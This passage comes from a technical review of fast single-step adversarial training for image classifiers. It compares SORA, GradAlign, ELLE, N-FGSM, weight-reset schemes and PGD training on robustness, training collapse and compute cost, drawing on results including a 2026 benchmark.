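In practice, SORA replaces the α in the numerator with 0.02, limits α* to 2ε, and uses a running average of v from earlier batches. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel value uniformly between 0 and α*. At ε = 8/255, these settings shorten the step only if v is below 0.68. The ratio v is related to PertAlign but is not a cosine, and it can miss curvature that PertAlign detects. At the FGSM corner of the two-pixel example, upward and downward curvature cancel, so v is exactly 1 and SORA would keep the longest step, although PertAlign is 0.92.

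On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step size in all but a few early batches. Teymourian and colleagues took this to mean that the loss remained linear enough. So SORA's results on this dataset are not a counterexample to the claim that linearity is necessary. Its adaptive rule also had almost no effect there, and the random variation in step sizes may have kept training stable.

PathMNIST is a better test because PertAlign was lower on average than on CIFAR-10 and SORA kept adjusting its step. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, while plain FGSM reached 0.42%. Without the adaptive step size, SORA's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05, so that SORA responds only when v falls below 0.20, lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 19.90%. On CIFAR-10 the same change made almost no difference.

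Single-step training can therefore tolerate some nonlinearity if the attack adapts to it. FGSM needs an accurate linear prediction over the full distance ε, but an attack with a shorter step needs one only over the length of that step. This is evidence that single-step training doesn't need strong linearity throughout the cube, though it may still need some.

### Nonlinearity as a warning sign

PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches, or about an eighth of a CIFAR-10 epoch, before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. SORA's running average gives each new batch a weight of 5%, so it mostly reflects the last 20 batches and can respond in time.

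The order of events is consistent with nonlinearity causing the loss of robustness, but also with both having a common cause and alignment reacting sooner. In either case, the measures are useful as warning signs if they are computed often enough during training. Pan tested two statistical warning signs, rising variance and rising correlation between successive values, on training curves with one entry per epoch. These signs appeared before collapse in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs. The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was no better as a warning sign, because gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs.

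### Resetting the weights

Pan explains the collapse as a drift of the weights in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Most of the drop in robustness occurred 60 to 80% of the way along the straight line described earlier, from averaged to collapsed weights.

This drift affects the averaged weights less. After each update, they move 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so they mainly reflect the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. Their accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout the collapse.

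Pan's remedy is to replace the current weights with the averaged ones when robustness drops:

1. After each epoch, measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, reset the weights to their average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and stop after five resets.

Pan added this reset rule to a single-step method that already penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and adversarial images. Without the rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed and ended at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, all four ended above 50%, averaging 50.45%.

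This comparison overstates the effect of the resets, because only one of the four runs triggered any. One of the other three used a seed that had collapsed without the rule, but this time it avoided collapse without triggering a reset. Pan notes that even adding measurements to the code can change which seeds collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

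Repeating one run with different reset rules gives better evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, the run ended at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, training was identical up to epoch 18, but the reset came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.94%. A reset fixed in advance at epoch 18 gave 49.99%. So an early reset can rescue a run, but by the next epoch the average may already be damaged.

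The reset did not help plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34%, about the same as in the benchmark. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting steadily in one direction, which moves their average too. This complicates the account of the collapse, because Pan measured the flat training loss in plain FGSM runs. A steady drift suggests that something in training pushes the weights towards the collapse, even if the slope is small.

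The drift also involved much of the network. In one collapsed network, Pan restored the groups of weights that accounted for most of the change. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This makes it less likely that a few outlying weights are responsible, a possibility the backdoor account might suggest.

Pan's results suggest that nonlinearity is a consequence of where the weights have moved, but they don't show that a network can be robust without being locally linear. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack was 0.75 to 0.83 at the averaged weights and 0.00 after the collapse. A reset therefore returns training to weights at which the single-step attack still works.

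### When a penalty causes masking

Pan's penalty compares the network's outputs at the adversarial example with those at the clean image. Pan warns against using the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image. The penalty would then train the network to flatten its outputs along the attack's path. This could hide the gradient that the attack needs without making the network robust in other directions. Pan reports that such a penalty destroyed robustness.

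Other results suggest that this doesn't always happen. Pan's own tables include a run with the penalty at the starting point that reached 49.85% under AutoAttack. Mehouachi and Jabari combined lᵖ-FGSM with a random start and a similar penalty, and reached 49.62% with no collapse in three runs. With the ordinary FGSM step and the same penalty, one of three runs collapsed, and its accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. Whether the penalty is safe may therefore depend on the attack used with it.

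## Do these regularizers still save compute over multi-step training?

A linearity penalty saves compute only if FGSM training with the penalty takes less time than multi-step training that gives the same robustness. In 2020, GradAlign clearly took less time than PGD-10 training but gave somewhat less robustness. PGD training with fewer steps is harder to beat, as is FGSM training with noise, which takes no more passes than plain FGSM.

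### A budget in passes

FGSM training takes 2 forward-backward passes per update, and PGD-k training takes k+1. A method that takes three times as long as FGSM training therefore uses about as much compute as 6 passes per update. The entries for GradAlign and ELLE below are converted from the original timings in this way.

| Training | Passes per update | Time relative to FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, N-FGSM | 2 | 1 |
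| ELLE | about 2.5 | 1.24 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| FGSM + GradAlign | about 6 | 3 |
| PGD-5 | 6 | 3 |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | about 7 | 3.5 |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 5.5 |

GradAlign takes about as much compute as PGD-5 training, twice as much as PGD-2 and a little over half as much as PGD-10. Counting layer operations gives a similar result. For a network with L layers, PGD-k training takes 2L operations per attack step and 3L − 1 for the weight update, or (2k+3)L − 1 in total. GradAlign takes 15L − 3 operations, about the same as PGD-6.

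ELLE's measured time on an A100 was lower than the budget for PGD-2, but its operation count, 14L − 4, is close to GradAlign's. Its place in the table therefore depends on how well the GPU can process its extra points in parallel.

### GradAlign against two-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion included PGD-2 training in their 2020 experiments. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 over five seeds, without early stopping.

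| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 14.30 ± 13.34% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.58 ± 0.24% | 28.88 ± 0.70% | 42.08 ± 0.25% | 24.04 ± 0.31% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 47.76 ± 0.77% | 29.80 ± 0.42% | 47.02 ± 0.83% | 31.26 ± 0.24% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 52.08 ± 0.48% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

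At 8/255, PGD-2 was more robust than GradAlign on both datasets and needed half the computation. At the larger radii, PGD-2 was no longer reliable. Its result on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 is roughly consistent with three of five runs falling to zero and two ending near 25%. GradAlign was stable in both settings, so the penalty has an advantage over PGD-2 only at the larger radii.

Where PGD-2 was unstable, combining it with GradAlign worked better than using either alone. On SVHN at 12/255, the second attack step added seven points to GradAlign's accuracy and required about one more pass per update. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it added only 0.9 points. The combination used about 64% of PGD-10's passes, but its accuracy was 3.4 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7 points lower on SVHN.

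PGD-2's lead at 8/255 also depends on the attack's starting point and step size. The table's version starts at the clean image and uses steps of ε/2. With a random start and the same step size, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 45.06%, below GradAlign's. Raising the step size to ε brought it back to 48.07%. Poorly chosen step sizes may explain some of the weak results for few-step training in earlier papers. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite a three-step baseline from 2019 that reached only 32.51%, even though it was evaluated with a weaker attack than theirs.

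Early stopping narrows GradAlign's advantage at large radii. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped each run before it collapsed, PGD-2 and GradAlign performed similarly on CIFAR-10, with GradAlign slightly ahead near 16/255. They cautioned that early stopping often lowers clean accuracy.

The most informative comparison at 16/255 would be with PGD-5, which uses about as much compute as GradAlign, but the 2020 experiments include no results between two and ten steps. PGD-10 was 4.4 points more robust than GradAlign at this radius, so if five steps are enough to prevent the collapse, PGD-5 could match GradAlign without needing a penalty or a choice of λ.

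### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published their benchmark in April 2026 because they considered existing results impossible to compare. Public leaderboards mix different networks, training schedules and amounts of synthetic data, so a higher score may have little to do with the training method. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them only on the original datasets.

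Every method uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, and results are averages over three seeds. The radius is 8/255, according to Pan, who later reused the protocol. Pan and Yao recorded accuracy, peak memory and total GPU training time. The ratios in the table are computed from their training times.

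| Dataset | Training | Time | Relative to FGSM | Memory | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1,996 s | 1.00 | 1.39 GB | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| | N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 0.97 | 1.39 GB | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| | GradAlign | 5,612 s | 2.81 | 2.01 GB | 47.99 ± 0.62% |
| | ELLE | 2,943 s | 1.47 | 2.50 GB | 32.46 ± 25.27% |
| | PGD, averaged | 7,027 s | 3.52 | 1.39 GB | 50.49 ± 0.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 2,072 s | 1.00 | 1.39 GB | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
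| | N-FGSM | 2,063 s | 1.00 | 1.39 GB | 24.86 ± 0.46% |
| | GradAlign | 5,613 s | 2.71 | 2.01 GB | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| | ELLE | 2,935 s | 1.42 | 2.51 GB | 21.21 ± 2.37% |
| | PGD, averaged | 7,015 s | 3.39 | 1.39 GB | 26.90 ± 0.17% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM | 8,109 s | 1.00 | 4.56 GB | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| | N-FGSM | 8,163 s | 1.01 | 4.56 GB | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| | GradAlign | 35,944 s | 4.43 | 6.76 GB | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
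| | ELLE | 19,270 s | 2.38 | 8.85 GB | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| | PGD, averaged | 28,573 s | 3.52 | 4.56 GB | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

"Averaged" marks PGD training with weight averaging. The benchmark paper describes averaging as common to all methods, yet it also lists a PGD entry without that label, which reached 44.33% on CIFAR-10. GradAlign beats the unlabelled entry on all three datasets, by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10, but loses to the averaged one on all three. The averaged entry is the fair comparison because GradAlign also used averaging.

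On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 20% less time than PGD training and was 2.5 points less robust. N-FGSM took about a third as long as GradAlign, and their accuracies differed by only 0.22 points, less than either standard deviation. On CIFAR-100, GradAlign was half a point ahead of N-FGSM but took 2.7 times as long.

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD training and was 1.9 points less robust. It was also less robust than N-FGSM, which finished in less than a quarter of the time.

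ELLE was always faster than PGD training, but it had no clear advantage over N-FGSM either. On CIFAR-10, the unstable seed discussed earlier lowered its average. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.7 points less robust than N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two were equally robust, but ELLE took 2.4 times as long and used almost twice as much memory.

### Which methods do save time?

GradAlign ranks 11th of the benchmark's 21 entries under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 8th on CIFAR-100 and 12th on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE ranks 21st, 17th and 7th. Pan and Yao also found that, on every dataset, at least one other method beats GradAlign on both time and robustness, and at least one beats ELLE on both.

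Other single-step methods do save a lot of time. LIET, which removes label information during training, reached 49.99% on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time that averaged PGD training took. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was slightly more robust than PGD (19.88% against 19.77%) and took 40% of the time. Pan and Yao helped create LIET, so a replication by another group would be valuable. But FGSM-RS-CS, a different group's variant of FGSM-RS designed to make convergence smoother, also clearly beat GradAlign. It reached 48.64% on CIFAR-10 in 1,824 seconds.

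Pan later reported a further improvement from combining penalties on output differences with weight resets. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with about 2 hours for PGD. The resulting model was about as robust as averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 (50.45% against 50.49%) and slightly more robust on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%). Single-step training can still halve the compute at 8/255, but the methods that achieve this in the benchmark don't penalize gradient misalignment or the three-point error.

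### Why the overhead grows on larger images

ELLE took about 1.5 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. Tiny-ImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10, and each has four times as many pixels, so a similar network has about eight times as much work per epoch. The training times grew by less than that:

| Training | Time on Tiny-ImageNet divided by time on CIFAR-10 |
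|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.1 |
| PGD, averaged | 4.1 |
| GradAlign | 6.4 |
| ELLE | 6.5 |

A likely explanation is that a batch of 128 small CIFAR images leaves part of the GPU idle. Larger images use more of the GPU, so FGSM and PGD training slow down by less than the increase in pixels. Larger images also leave less idle capacity for ELLE's extra points, which therefore add more time. ELLE needs about 2.8 times as many layer operations as FGSM, and its measured ratio of 2.4 approaches that.

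This explanation is an inference from the timings, because Pan and Yao don't report how busy the GPU was. One earlier result doesn't fit it well. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also timed a WideResNet-28-10 on an A100, with the same batch size of 128. That network needs far more computation per image than a ResNet-18, so it should have kept the GPU busy, but ELLE and FGSM still had similar training times. Pan and Yao may have used a different GPU, and their reimplementation of ELLE may be less efficient than the original.

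GradAlign's slowdown is harder to explain. Its running time rose from 2.8 to 4.4 times that of FGSM, although it needs 3 times as many layer operations as FGSM at any image size. Pan and Yao conclude that GradAlign takes too much compute to be practical at higher resolutions. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a slowdown of only about 3 times on ImageNet, where the images are larger still, so resolution alone can't explain the increase. The benchmark's software or hardware may have handled double backpropagation inefficiently in this case.

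Both penalties also need more memory than PGD training. A PGD attack can discard the intermediate values of each step before it starts the next, so more steps take longer but don't need more memory. In the benchmark, PGD training used as much memory as FGSM training, while GradAlign used 1.4 to 1.5 times as much and ELLE 1.8 to 1.9 times. On a GPU with little memory, a penalty can force a smaller batch, as GradAlign did on ImageNet.

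### The cost of choosing λ

These times are for single runs with settings chosen in advance. On a new dataset, someone has to find a suitable λ, and even a short search can use up the saving. The benchmark's CIFAR-10 times show how quickly this happens:

- **GradAlign:** Two full runs take 11,225 seconds, compared with 7,027 for one PGD run. Trying a single extra value of λ therefore costs more than the penalty saves.
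- **ELLE:** Two full runs take 5,886 seconds, which is still less than one PGD run, but three take 8,829.

On Tiny-ImageNet, a second ELLE run already exceeds the time for PGD training.

Shorter trial runs reduce the compute needed to tune λ. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested five values of λ for ELLE in 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, then reused one of them for 200 epochs. For a single radius, the trials and the final run add up to 350 epochs. An ELLE epoch takes 1.24 times as long as an FGSM epoch, so this equals about 434 FGSM epochs. By the pass budget, 200 epochs of PGD-10 would take as long as 1,100 FGSM epochs, and 200 epochs of PGD-2 as long as 300. With tuning included, ELLE still takes less than half as long as PGD-10, but it is no longer faster than PGD-2. However, a λ chosen in short runs doesn't always work in long ones, as GradAlign's erratic 200-epoch results showed.

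The search is unnecessary if a published value works, but the failures described earlier show that published values don't always work. Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods involve a large amount of hidden tuning, which is often needed to keep training stable.

The newest methods also need tuning. The penalty weight that Pan used on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, accuracy peaked at a weight of 1.25, less than a third of the CIFAR-10 value, and a weight of 2 was too high. Pan's tables list more than 30 CIFAR-100 runs with different settings and seeds. At about an hour each, they took at least as long as 15 PGD runs. Some were experiments that a user wouldn't need to repeat, but the published time of 1.05 hours still leaves out most of the compute.

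PGD training also has settings, such as the number and size of its steps. The step size made a difference of only three points for PGD-2 with a random start, whereas a wrong λ can destroy all of a network's robustness.

### Collapses that the benchmark hides

The benchmark averages the weights and selects checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, and both practices make a collapse hard to see in the final results. Pan examined the benchmark's released training curves and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed. A run counted as collapsed if its PGD-10 accuracy fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stayed below 10% for three more, while its FGSM accuracy stayed above 30%. In 7 of the 11 runs, the averaged weights did not collapse within the 100 epochs, and in the other 4 they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later than the current weights.

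The benchmark therefore favours methods that are prone to collapse, and it understates how much a penalty helps when training lacks such safeguards. A user who keeps only the final, unaveraged weights would see a much larger difference between FGSM and GradAlign than the 10.7 points in the table.

But these safeguards take less compute than either penalty. Testing 1,000 images with PGD-10 takes about 10,000 forward-backward passes, counting one per image and step. An FGSM epoch on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 98,000, or two per image. Checking robustness after every epoch therefore adds about 10% to the compute for FGSM training, while ELLE adds at least 24%.

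This kind of check can also fail. One of Pan's collapsed networks had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images but only 7.57% under AutoAttack on the test images, so selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy would not have rejected it.

### Settings that the benchmark doesn't cover

The benchmark doesn't include PGD-2, a baseline that did well against GradAlign in 2020. If PGD-2 takes 1.5 times as long as FGSM, it would need about 3,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, about the same as ELLE, and 12,200 on Tiny-ImageNet, much less than either penalty. Its robustness after 100 epochs is harder to predict because the 2020 result came from 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that this schedule may act as implicit early stopping.

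All the timings above are also for convolutional networks. Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA and competing methods on several architectures, including a vision transformer, but they compared time and memory on a PreActResNet-18. The ratios could differ for transformers, because the layer counts behind the factor of three include only multiplications by weights, and attention layers also multiply activations by each other.

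The most important omission is large radii, since noise alone usually prevents the collapse at 8/255. The best evidence on larger radii comes from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with three seeds. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Radius ε | N-FGSM | ELLE-A | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12/255 | 30.56% | 28.17% | 30.61% | 33.55% |
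| 18/255 | 16.63% | 14.75% | 16.36% | 21.30% |
| 22/255 | 11.39% | 13.58% | 14.15% | 16.26% |
| 24/255 | 11.09% | 12.99% | 13.15% | 15.44% |

At radii up to 18/255, N-FGSM was at least as robust as ELLE-A with plain FGSM, and adding the penalty to N-FGSM changed little. At 22/255 and 24/255, adding it raised accuracy by two to three points, but even PGD-10 training was only about six points better than random guessing among the ten classes at those radii. On SVHN, the penalty helped at smaller radii. Adding it to N-FGSM raised accuracy from 33.28% to 35.33% at 10/255, and by more at 12/255.

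In these settings, ELLE-A reaches part of PGD-10's robustness with less than a quarter of the compute, counted in forward and backward passes. PGD training with three to five steps would take 1.6 to 2.4 times as much compute as ELLE, and could be more robust. Results for those step counts at large radii would show whether the penalty is the better use of limited compute.
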